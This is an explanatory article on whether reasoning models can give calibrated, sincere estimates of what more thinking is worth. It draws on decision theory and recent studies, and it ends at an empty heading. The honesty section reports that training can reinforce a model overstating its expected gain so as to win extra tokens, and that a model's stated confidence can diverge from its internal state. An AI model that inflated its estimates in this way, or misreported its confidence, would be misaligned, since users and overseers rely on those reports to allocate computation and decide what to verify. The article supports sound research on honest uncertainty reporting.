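# Can reasoning models learn honest estimates of the value of further computation?

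## What is being estimated, and what would make the estimate honest?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working, called a chain of thought, is ordinary text that the model produces one token at a time (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts its length at anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands for a single request. Every token costs money and takes time, so at each point in the chain it makes sense to ask whether more thinking will improve the answer enough to justify both. Decision theorists call the expected improvement, minus the money and time spent, the value of computation. A model that estimated this value well could stop at the right moment, and if it also reported the estimate honestly, its users would know when more computation was worth buying.

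### How reasoning models learn, and who sets the effort

A common training recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes chains that end in a correct answer more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this, samples a group of attempts at the same problem, scores each one, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three attempts out of eight are right, GRPO makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight are right, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

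The reward is usually just one or zero, which matters a good deal for honesty. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and declining to answer gets the same reward as an error. Such a reward also doesn't penalize length unless the developers add a penalty.

Users of commercial models have some control over how long the models think. The older control is a token budget, a ceiling on the number of tokens. Google Cloud's *Thinking* page still lists one for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, as a soft limit that the model may overshoot, but from Gemini 3 onward users choose a level from minimal to high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejects any request that sets a thinking budget, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* says the old setting has no direct replacement. Users instead choose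 an effort level from low to max, which Anthropic's *Effort* page describes as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI has a similar scale from none to max, although its GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". Hard caps now apply only to total output, which includes both thinking and the answer.

The model mostly decides how much thinking a question deserves. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* page, Claude weighs how complex the input is on each request and decides whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. This is effectively a judgement about the value of further computation. The effort setting seems to change how much improvement the model requires before it uses more tokens, more than it limits the number of tokens. Users have only rough averages to guide them. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises that the default level, high, already provides most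 of the gain in capability, and that gains above it are uneven and depend on the task.

### Three choices on one problem

One example problem is to count the ways to make change for a dollar using pennies, nickels, dimes and quarters (worth 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents).

Suppose a model starts by listing combinations one at a time. After forty lines, the list is out of order and two entries are repeats. The model can stop and guess the answer, continue the list, or abandon it and either try another method or tell the user that it has no answer.

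Suppose the model abandons the list and sorts the combinations by the number of quarters. It finds 121 ways with no quarters, 72 with one, 36 with two and 12 with three, for a total of 241. It then faces the same choice again. If it stops here, it will be wrong, because it has missed the 242nd way, which is four quarters. A few more lines of checking would probably catch the mistake. But once the model has reached 242 and checked it, another thousand tokens can only confirm the answer or replace it with a wrong one.

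Two probabilities matter at each of these points. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that the answer is correct if the chain ends here. The final-answer forecast is the probability, judged from here, that the answer will be correct if the chain runs its course. At 241 the stop-now accuracy is zero, while the final-answer forecast may be high. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls these quantities "commitment" and "verdict" respectively, and uses an example to show why the final-answer forecast alone is not enough to decide whether to stop. Two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being correct in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now raises expected accuracy by 25 points in the first chain and lowers it by 25 points in the second.

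So an estimate of what more thinking is worth needs both probabilities and the cost of the tokens. Deciding whether to abandon an attempt also requires estimating what a fresh start, or an answer of "I don't know", would be worth. Most research on confidence in language models measures only how likely an answer is to be right, which is one part of this estimate.

### Where the estimate can sit

The estimate is most visible in the model's own text. For example, a model might write that it is 80% sure of its total and that a check would raise this to 95%. But the model generates these numbers in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they are closely connected to whatever produced the answer.

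An estimate can also come from the model's internals. As a model writes, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes probes as small classifiers that read out information from these activations without modifying the model. A trained head does a similar job, but it is a small extra output that developers attach to the model and train to give the estimate directly. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which most customers do not have.

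A model's behaviour also implies an estimate. If a model ends its chain at 241, that implies a check was not worth the extra computation, whatever the model wrote about its confidence. Economists infer beliefs from choices in much this way, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried it on language models. In each of three domains, they took 500 cases, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked the model 16 differently framed questions about each. They then fitted a single hidden number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. This worked well for highly capable models, with ranking scores between about 0.8 and 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much less well for weaker ones. This is decent evidence that "belief" can be a useful word for what strong models have, at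 least about yes-or-no facts. However, the questions concerned patients, games and experiments, so the results don't show whether beliefs about the value of further thinking are as consistent.

The estimates in these places can be quite different. Xi and colleagues compared the stated confidence of two reasoning models with a probe that read the activations between the chain of thought and the answer. They measured expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's error was 5 to 38 times lower. On the hardest set, one of the models, Qwen3-14B, got under 7% of the questions right. Its stated confidence was off by 66 percentage points on average, and the probe's estimate by 7.5.

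In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without mentioning that anything would follow. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or withhold it. The stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and the pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. Stated confidence therefore looks more like a measure of how willing the model is to stand by its answer than of the evidence for it. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities measure fairly well the belief implied by a capable model's other responses, although a stated probability can match the model's behaviour when both are wrong about the world.

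Researchers train confidence probes on labels of right and wrong answers, so a probe may pick out information that the model never uses when it states its confidence. A well-calibrated probe is therefore not enough to show that the model "really knows" the truth and misreports it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer predicted both the model's stated confidence and a separately calibrated confidence score, but the two predictions were largely independent of each other. Both measures seem to reflect only part of a richer internal state.

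### Three tests of honesty

Researchers use "honesty" loosely here. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets the goal as confidence that equals accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as a model's ability to state both what it believes and what is factually accurate, but these conflict when the model believes something false. It is clearer to ask separately whether an estimate is calibrated, whether it is sincere, and whether it remains both once something depends on it.

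An estimate is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Of all the answers a model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. Similarly, where a model predicts that 1,000 more tokens will add ten points of accuracy, accuracy on those problems should rise by about ten points on average. A calibrated estimate can still be uninformative. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Likewise, a model that predicted the average gain for every problem would be calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't help it decide when to stop.

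An estimate is sincere if the model says what its internal state predicts. Yona and colleagues call a close relative of this "faithful uncertainty". They make it observable by treating a model as internally uncertain if it would be likely to give a conflicting answer when asked again. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a score of this kind, which is one minus the average gap, across the sentences of a response, between how decisive the wording sounds and how confident the model internally is. The score does not depend on whether the sentences are true.

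An estimate can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a model's internal state accurately predicts a 90% chance of success on half of its problems and 30% on the rest. If it writes "60%" every time, its reports are calibrated, because it is right 60% of the time overall, but insincere, because they omit a distinction that its internal state contains. Now suppose a model is internally 95% sure whenever it finishes a sum like the one that gave 241, and says so, but only half of those sums are right. Its reports are sincere but badly calibrated, and asking it to be more candid wouldn't help, because it already reports its internal estimate.

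The remaining test is whether calibration and sincerity last when training or decisions depend on the estimate. A change of conditions alone can sometimes break them. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) raises the concern that a stopping rule calibrated in one setting will keep running in another, where its guarantee no longer applies. Similarly, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on trivia questions still ranked answers usefully on mathematics problems, but its probabilities no longer meant the same thing.

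Incentives are a more worrying cause of failure. Suppose an operator grants 5,000 extra tokens whenever a model predicts a gain of more than ten points, then trains the model on correctness alone. Chains that happen to overstate the gain get more tokens and so reach the right answer more often, and training reinforces the overstatement along with the rest of the chain. This can happen even if the estimate was calibrated and sincere when the operator began to rely on it. Ordinary training can also harm calibration without this feedback loop. Sarfati and colleagues note that RLVR can worsen calibration while accuracy improves, because a one-or-zero reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after initial training and lose some of that calibration in later stages. Rewards that are highest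 for truthful forecasts might counter this, but a good calibration score on a frozen model is not evidence that they have.

### What a bad estimate costs

The most obvious problem is wasted computation. Zhou and colleagues replayed chains from two small reasoning models on competition-style mathematics and let an oracle, which could see the correct answers, stop each chain at its best point. This saved 39% of the tokens and raised accuracy by about two points. Real stopping rules can't see the answers, so the 39% shows how much computation was unnecessary, not how much could be saved in practice. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that look things up over many turns, which keep collecting confirmation after the answer can already be determined, until they run out of turns.

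Models may also put their effort in the wrong places. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and models on the same visual puzzles. On a given puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts lasted longer than their successful ones. A set of intuitive-reasoning questions gave the same pattern, but a third task, on relational reasoning, did not clearly do so. Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the result compares different models rather than successful and failed attempts by the same model. Still, it is what we would expect if models were poor at noticing when a line of work had stopped making progress.

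Stopping too early can reduce accuracy. In an experiment on 387 questions, *VERS* (2026) let a model think until four successive checks produced the same answer, typically after about 540 tokens. Stopping there gave lower accuracy than letting the model continue. Evidently, a model can sometimes still correct an answer that has settled, so a rule that stops at that point will prevent some corrections. Crude token caps can do worse. OpenAI warns that a request may hit its output limit before any visible answer appears, in which case the customer pays for the thinking and gets no answer. It suggests that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

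Finally, people act on what a model says, or seems to say, about its own prospects. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort setting in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, affects not only thinking time but also how much Claude verifies and how far it pushes through a task before checking in. A user who hears that a task is finished or hopeless has to decide whether to pay for another try. The visible reasoning is a poor guide. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "check" open sentences about as often after a model has fixed on its answer as before, so they do not reliably show that it is still reconsidering. Yona and colleagues argue that honest reports of uncertainty become a safety requirement as models' outputs get harder to verify, because people can use these reports to decide where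 to look more closely. A report that more thinking would not help is especially hard to verify. Anyone can check that there are 242 ways to change a dollar, but the only direct way to check that further effort would have been wasted is to have the model keep working.

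## When does decision theory say to stop thinking?

Decision theorists studied this question long before reasoning models existed, mostly for chess programs and medical software. They concluded that a reasoner should stop when no further computation would bring enough benefit to justify the time and resources it uses. The hard part is working out how much benefit a computation would bring. For some reasoners, more thinking has negative value even when it uses no time or resources.

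### From Good to Russell and Wefald

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I rationality means obeying the axioms of decision theory regardless of how much time and effort the reasoning takes, while Type II rationality takes that time and effort into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace this distinction to a paper Good wrote in 1952, and credit his 1968 work on chess with introducing the use of decision theory to control a program's search. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) report in *Selecting Computations* that James Matheson, also in 1968, independently noted that a decision maker could value a computation the way economists value information, by how much it is expected to improve the decision.

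Horvitz and colleagues showed how a program could calculate the expected value of computation. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from an illness such as pneumonia. If she needs one and treatment comes late, her heart may stop. The program estimates the probability of respiratory failure by gradually narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower bound, and the ventilator is the better choice if the probability is above a certain threshold. Further computation helps only if it might move the estimate across that threshold. The program therefore checks periodically whether continuing is worth the delay, and makes its recommendation once it isn't. On a network of 37 medical variables,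 the gap between the bounds halved roughly every 36 seconds on the hardware of the time, and in sample cases the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to game-playing programs, and their *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) is a standard reference for the theory. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, including when to stop.

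### The formula

In its simplest form, the value of a computation is:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max E[U | b′] − max E[U | b] ] − cost(c)

Here b is what the reasoner currently believes, and c is a computation it could do next, such as writing another hundred tokens. U is the utility of an answer, which we can set to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. E[U | b] is then the probability, given b, that a particular answer is right, and "max" takes the highest of these probabilities across the possible answers. If the beliefs are calibrated, max E[U | b] is the stop-now accuracy.

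The symbol b′ stands for the belief the reasoner will hold after doing c. The reasoner can't know this belief in advance, so the outer E averages over the computation's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The term cost(c) is the penalty for doing the computation, in the same units as U. For a reasoning model, this is the number of tokens times a per-token penalty λ, which is the minimum expected reward one more token must add to be worth generating. If λ is 0.00001, 1,000 tokens have to raise accuracy by at least one percentage point.

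The rule is to do whichever computation has the highest value, and to stop when none has a positive value.

It follows that a computation has no value if it can't change the answer, even if it would make the reasoner more confident. It also follows that no amount of thinking can determine when a model should stop unless somebody has decided how many tokens a right answer is worth. Two users with different values of λ should want the same model, with the same beliefs, to stop at different points.

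The best time to stop can depend heavily on the penalty for each second of computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a program whose answer improves more and more slowly, with quality after t seconds equal to 1 − e^(−kt). The program should stop when the rate of improvement falls to the penalty per second. With k = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.04 per second, that happens after 9.16 seconds. Doubling the penalty reduces the stopping time to 2.23 seconds and the net value of the computation from 0.23 to 0.02.

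### Why looking one step ahead fails

That smooth curve makes it easy to decide when to stop, because each second of thinking is worth less than the one before. Once a second isn't worthwhile, no later second will be either. But the value of further thinking often doesn't fall this steadily.

Suppose a model faces a yes/no question and believes "yes" with probability 0.6. It can run a check that gives the right verdict 60% of the time. If the verdict is "yes", the model's belief in "yes" rises to about 0.69, and if it is "no", the belief falls to exactly 0.5. Either way, "yes" is still at least as good an answer as "no", so expected accuracy stays at 0.6 and the check has no value. Under the formula, the model should therefore stop if there is any penalty for running the check.

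Now suppose the model can run two checks whose errors are independent. Both come out "no" with probability 0.24, and in that case the model should assign "no" a probability of 0.6 and change its answer. This raises expected accuracy from 0.600 to 0.648. The first check alone doesn't raise accuracy, but the second can't help without it. If the first check says "yes", a second can't change the answer, so the model should run the second only after a "no". It then uses 1.48 checks on average, and the plan is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each check is less than about 3.2 percentage points of accuracy.

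The formula goes wrong here because it values each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this single-step assumption while showing that it was "untenable in general". Their Othello program still soundly beat a conventional search that used the same evaluation of positions, and it examined significantly fewer positions. A one-step rule can evidently work well for choosing between computations, even though it is a bad way to decide when to stop.

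The one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it would continue, the optimal rule would continue too. Stopping is guaranteed to be optimal if the one-step rule would stop now and in every state the reasoner could reach from here. The yes/no example fails this condition, because a single "no" leads to a belief of 0.5, where the next check is worth ten points.

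This matters a lot for chains of thought, where the smallest step is a token. Few individual tokens change which answer looks best, so a model that estimated the value of each token separately would stop almost immediately. A useful estimate has to cover a longer stretch of work, and someone has to choose how long.

### The full solution

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give a fuller definition, which they attribute to Russell and Wefald. The value of a computation is the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the penalties for all the computations performed. To calculate this, researchers model thinking as a metalevel Markov decision process. Its states are the beliefs the reasoner could hold, and its actions are the available computations plus the option to stop and answer. Each computation moves the reasoner to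 a new belief with some known probability and incurs a penalty. Stopping ends the process and yields the expected utility of the best answer at that point.

The value V of being in a state is then the better of two options:

V(b) = max{ max E[U | b], E[V(b′)] − cost(c) }

The first term is what the reasoner gets by answering now, and the second is what it gets by doing the best available computation and then facing the same choice again. Because V appears on both sides, the definition accounts for more than the next step. If the number of computations is limited, one can calculate V by working backwards from the last.

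In the yes/no example, if the model can run as many independent checks as it likes, with a penalty of one accuracy point per check, the best plan is to keep checking until its belief in either answer reaches a certain level.

| Stop when belief in either answer reaches | Average number of checks | Net gain over answering now |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 2.8 | 6.4 points |
| 77% | 7.1 | 10.0 points |
| 84% | 12.4 | 11.1 points |
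| 88% | 18.2 | 10.2 points |

So the model should run about a dozen checks on average on a question where the one-step rule would not run any. (A real model that rechecks its own work tends to repeat its own mistakes, so its checks would be worth less than independent ones.)

Even the optimal plan will sometimes run for a very long time. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information (the gain from being told the right answer) divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, that is 0.4 divided by 0.01, or 40 checks, but a single run can go longer. If the checks keep disagreeing, the model stays near 50% and should keep going, because what it has already spent is gone and the next check is as valuable as it was before. In a few cases it will spend more on the question than a right answer was worth, so a single very long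 chain is poor evidence of a bad stopping rule.

For most realistic problems, nobody can calculate V exactly, so Callaway and colleagues use lower and upper limits on it. If answers get better on average with more computation, the benefit of computing optimally is at least the benefit of one step and at most the value of perfect information. In the yes/no example, these limits are 0 and 40 points, and the best plan gains 23.5 points before costs. Because the limits are far apart, Callaway and colleagues estimate the true value as a weighted mixture of the two (plus a third quantity for problems with several unknowns), minus a multiple of the cost. A program learns the weights by trial and error.

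They first tried this on a problem much like the yes/no example, with at most 29 checks, where they could also calculate the optimum. The mixture that best fitted the true value put all the weight on the one-step benefit when the penalty per check was high, and moved most of it to the value of perfect information when the penalty was low. This makes sense, because a reasoner that can take many steps should care more about what they could reveal together than about the next one. The learned rule scored within about 5% of the optimum at every penalty level, and about 20% better on average than the one-step rule. Since a single token takes very little compute, reasoning models are usually in the low-penalty range, where looking one step ahead does worst.

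### Deciding how to think also costs thought

The analysis so far leaves out the computation needed to decide whether to continue. A model that used 500 tokens to estimate whether to use 300 more would have done better to just use the 300. It could first estimate whether the estimate was worth making, but that would take computation too, and so on without end.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues examine this regress for machines that must plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that deciding optimally between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself. Computer scientists generally regard polynomial growth as manageable, but the extra work is still too large to ignore, so the rover has to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan.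 The construction in their proof also runs the planner to completion to find out how it would progress, and by then the rover would already have its plan and no longer have to decide whether planning was worthwhile. They conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical, and suggest predicting the planner's progress from regularities in its behavior.

In 1990, Horvitz and Breese addressed a version of the regress that they called the metareasoning-partition problem. They divide the total time into three parts: carrying out the solution, planning how to carry it out, and working out the best split between those two. Working out the split would normally start the regress, but in their models a short formula gives the answer, so this part takes a small, fixed amount of time that they add to the total. This works well when someone already knows how quickly the work improves with effort, but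 it doesn't help a reasoner that has to discover that on each new problem.

Deciding how to allocate computation can also be a hard computational problem in its own right. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, gives the example of a newspaper company with delivery fleets in three cities and a program that improves each fleet's routes. With five hours of computing before the trucks leave, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all of them on the third city, whose routes improve only after a long delay. Because one more hour changes the whole schedule, there is no obvious way to build a good plan piece by piece. The problem would be easy if returns always diminished, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove that in general it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every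 case efficiently, even if the company can predict perfectly how much each hour will save.

Two related problems are at least as hard. One is deciding which of several options to investigate next. The other is choosing which questions to ask, and in what order, to find out what situation the reasoner is in. The second problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Hay and colleagues add that index rules, which score each option separately and pursue the highest, can fail once several options compete.

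These results mainly concern choosing where to direct further thinking. Deciding whether to continue or stop a single chain is easier in principle. But an exact solution would still have to account for how the model's beliefs might change over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length.

Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning, and there are good reasons to agree. Hardness results concern the worst case and the exact optimum, and a reasoner can do well without handling every case or finding the exact optimum. Horvitz and colleagues suggested doing the difficult analysis in advance and storing the resulting policy for the program to look up. Learning is another way to do the work in advance. Callaway and colleagues report that their learned rule achieved 99.1% of the best possible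 score on a problem with several options to investigate. The one-step rule scored 0.60 against the optimum of 0.66, and a rule of always thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20.

These replies rely on a different standard of success, which Russell and Devika Subramanian called bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if no other program would do better on the same machine, counting the time spent thinking. Its individual decisions about thinking don't have to be optimal. The regress is then much less of a problem. A trained reasoning model can decide whether to end its chain in the same pass through the network that produces the next token, with almost no extra computation. Any deliberation behind that decision took place during training.

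A drawback of this solution is that a good stopping policy need not contain an honest estimate. If a program doubled every net value of computation it calculated, the positive values would stay positive and the highest would stay the highest, so it would make the same choices and earn the same reward. Success at stopping therefore shows that the estimates have the right sign and order, but not that they have the right size, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more tokens.

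### Why free thinking can't hurt an ideal reasoner

Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent expects a decision made after receiving free information to be at least as good as one made now, and better if the information might change the decision. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

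The proof compares an agent that decides now, and so must pick the same answer whatever the information turns out to be, with an agent that waits and can pick the best answer for each possible result. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the first agent gets the maximum of an average and the second gets the average of the maxima, which can't be smaller.

The two checks from earlier show this in numbers. These are the probabilities of each result occurring and each answer being right:

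| Result of two checks | "Yes" is right | "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 0.216 | 0.064 |
| One of each | 0.288 | 0.192 |
| Both say no | 0.096 | 0.144 |

An agent that answers now has to choose one column, and the better column adds up to 0.600. Waiting lets it choose the larger number in each row, which raises the total to 0.648.

Good's proof concerns information from outside, such as the result of an experiment, whereas a model doing arithmetic learns nothing new about the world. Skyrms shows that the theorem extends to pure thought if the agent trusts its own thinking. Trust here means that if the agent supposes it will end up giving a claim a probability of 80%, its current probability for the claim under that supposition is also 80%, and the same holds for every other figure. The agent's current probability must then equal the probability it expects to have after more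 thinking, which makes the sequence of its probabilities a martingale. If it expects more thinking to make it more confident of "yes", it should be more confident already.

Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. Gathering the information must not disturb the thing the agent cares about. Lighting a match to check that it is dry violates this assumption, because the test uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. A prisoner should turn down free evidence if he expects a villain to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. A compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst option should also turn it down.

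### When having thought longer is a disadvantage

Even a perfect Bayesian can end up worse off by knowing more if someone else is predicting what it will do. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the independence of acts and states of the world as one of the theorem's requirements, and notes that the guarantee does not hold in games where they are dependent.

Schwarz gives an example with two boxes. Before choosing one, you may look out of the window to see if it is raining. The weather is irrelevant, but a reliable predictor has already guessed whether you would look. If the guess was that you would, there is $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If the guess was that you wouldn't, there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. Suppose you think either guess equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average.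 If you do look, you will conclude that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth only 50 cents. So you should refuse to look, although looking is free. (This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about and ignores what it is a sign of.)

Thinking can affect a decision in the same way as making an observation. In a forum thread, *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?*, the original poster complains that updateless decision theory (UDT) neglects the question of how long to think before acting. Under UDT, an agent follows whichever policy would have seemed best before it learned anything. One reply gives a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that visibly holds $1,000,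 and the closed box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. In the variant, the agent can think for long enough to prove what the predictor concluded. Once it has proved that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, the prediction is a known fact, and the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

An agent that settled its policy earlier could do better. It could decide to take only one box if it finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both. Taking one box would make that prediction wrong, so the predictor is less likely to make it. The reply makes a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player can adopt a policy of predicting the other's move and copying it, which makes cooperation the other player's best move.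 The player has to think long enough to discover this policy, but not so long that it already knows what the other will do.

The commenter describes part of this as speculation and has no worked-out theory of where to draw the line. The practical advice, which is more modest than the examples suggest, is to think for as long as you can but decide early how you will use the conclusions. The problem doesn't arise for most of what reasoning models do, such as counting the ways to change a dollar, because the answer doesn't depend on how long anyone is expected to spend finding it.

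### Reasoners that don't update like Bayesians

For language models, the assumption about updating is the more serious worry. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7, which is correct given its evidence. It then runs a check that takes no time or compute and is 60% reliable, but it treats the check as 80% reliable. If the check returns "no", the model switches its answer, although "yes" is still the better bet at about 61%. Its final answer therefore always matches the check's result, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. The model would still have estimated that the check was well worth running, because it expected to be right 80% of the time afterwards.

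There is some evidence that language models break the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet debating forum, and whether a conference would accept particular papers. A separate model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supported a claim at the start and end of the reasoning. They then fitted a line to test whether the starting rating predicted the change. For a Bayesian, its slope should be zero. They found violations across models, subjects and prompts, in a direction they call entrenchment, where a model that starts by leaning towards a claim tends to end up leaning further towards it.

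A positive slope can also come from good reasoning, because honest work would strengthen first impressions that were right but too cautious. Results from He and colleagues partly address this possibility. Where the truth was later known, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, as we would expect if much of the added confidence was unearned. However, their measure captures the belief expressed in the text, which may differ from the model's internal state.

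Other work supports both the finding and this reservation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models violated the martingale property on simple artificial data, but warns that a researcher who sees only a model's sampled outputs can mistake sampling noise for a change in belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' updates with the correct ones over repeated rounds of games. In early rounds, the beliefs that researchers read from the models' internals followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs the models stated, but the updating got worse as the interaction went on. If long chains of thought behave like long games, updating would be least reliable late in a chain, when a model usually has to decide whether to stop. In a more favourable result that He and colleagues also mention, models shown a large number of coin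 flips updated roughly as they should despite a biased starting point.

For a reasoner like this, the formula's first term needs correcting. It is the accuracy the model expects, by its own beliefs, to have after more thinking, but a user cares about the accuracy of the answer the model will actually give. That accuracy can be lower than the accuracy of stopping now, in which case more thinking has negative value at any token price, including zero. This possibility also undermines the lower limit that Callaway and colleagues use, because they assume that answers improve on average with more computation. Whether answers do improve has to be measured separately for each model and kind of problem.

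## What does more thinking change in practice?

Researchers can test whether a model's answers improve as it thinks by interrupting its chain of thought at intervals, making it answer, and comparing these answers with the one it gives if it finishes. Zhou and colleagues did this with six small reasoning models, and also worked out what the theory of stopping implies for a chain of thought. They found that more thinking usually improved an answer or left it unchanged, and seldom made a right answer wrong. Others have reported much larger losses of right answers, though much of the disagreement seems to come from how they measured these losses.

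### Why a forecast of the final answer doesn't settle when to stop

The stop-now accuracy is p, and the final-answer forecast is q. The forecast applies if the model continues in its usual way until it answers or runs out of tokens. An exact forecast equals the true probability, given everything the model has written so far.

An exact forecast has no predictable drift, which means that the text so far gives no clue whether the forecast is about to rise or fall. Suppose q is 50% now, and that after another 500 tokens it will be either 80% or 40%, with equal chances. The average of those is 60%, so 60% of such chains will end correct, and the forecast should have been 60% already. In symbols, let Y be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let H(t) be the text up to step t:

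E[q(t+1) | H(t)] = E[ E[Y | H(t+1)] | H(t) ] = E[Y | H(t)] = q(t)

This is the martingale property again, but here it holds even if the model reasons poorly. If a model tends to replace right answers with wrong ones as it keeps thinking, an exact forecast already accounts for that. A steady forecast is therefore no evidence that further thinking is harmless.

Stop-now accuracy is under no such constraint. It should tend to rise while a model is making progress, and it will tend to fall if the model is second-guessing a good answer. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so p and q must meet, at either 1 or 0. Since q isn't expected to move in the meantime, any gap between them has to close through expected changes in p:

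q(t) − p(t) = expected total of all the remaining changes in p

The two chains from the first section each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but their current answers are right 75% and 25% of the time. Stop-now accuracy will therefore fall by an average of 25 points by the end of the first chain and rise by an average of 25 points by the end of the second. Zhou and colleagues show that two such chains can have the same forecast, q, at every step until the outcome is known, so someone watching only q could not tell which one to stop.

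Forecasts from real models are not exact. When Zhou and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to predict the final outcome, the predictions drifted in partly foreseeable ways, about as much as those of their probes for stop-now accuracy. They could not establish why, but the activations may lose information. Suppose the activations at one step contain a clue, right 80% of the time, about whether the chain will succeed, and the clue is gone at the next step. Whenever the clue points to success, the forecast of a probe that reads only the current activations will fall from 80% to 50%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated given the activations at their own step, yet the fall between them is predictable, which it would not be if the forecasts were exact.

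### The value of running to the end

Adding the price of tokens gives the value of letting the chain finish:

value of running to the end = q − p − λ × (expected remaining tokens)

If each of the two chains has about 5,000 tokens left and λ is 0.00001, the penalty for finishing either one is equivalent to five points of accuracy. After subtracting it, finishing the first chain is worth −30 points and finishing the second is worth +20. If λ were five times larger, the second chain would not be worth finishing either, so a model can be right to stop even when it expects its answer to improve.

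This formula compares only stopping now with running to the end. A model can also continue for a while and then stop, and if it uses that option well, the option can only raise the value of continuing. Suppose accuracy is 60% if the model stops now, the next 1,000 tokens will raise it to 80%, and the 4,000 after that will lower it to 55%. At λ = 0.00001, running to the end is worth −10 points, while thinking for 1,000 tokens and then answering is worth +19.

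So a positive value is enough reason to continue, but the formula can give a negative value even when continuing is worthwhile, because it misses gains that arrive and are later lost. Like the one-step rule from the previous section, it can err only by stopping too early.

### How often does a model lose a correct answer?

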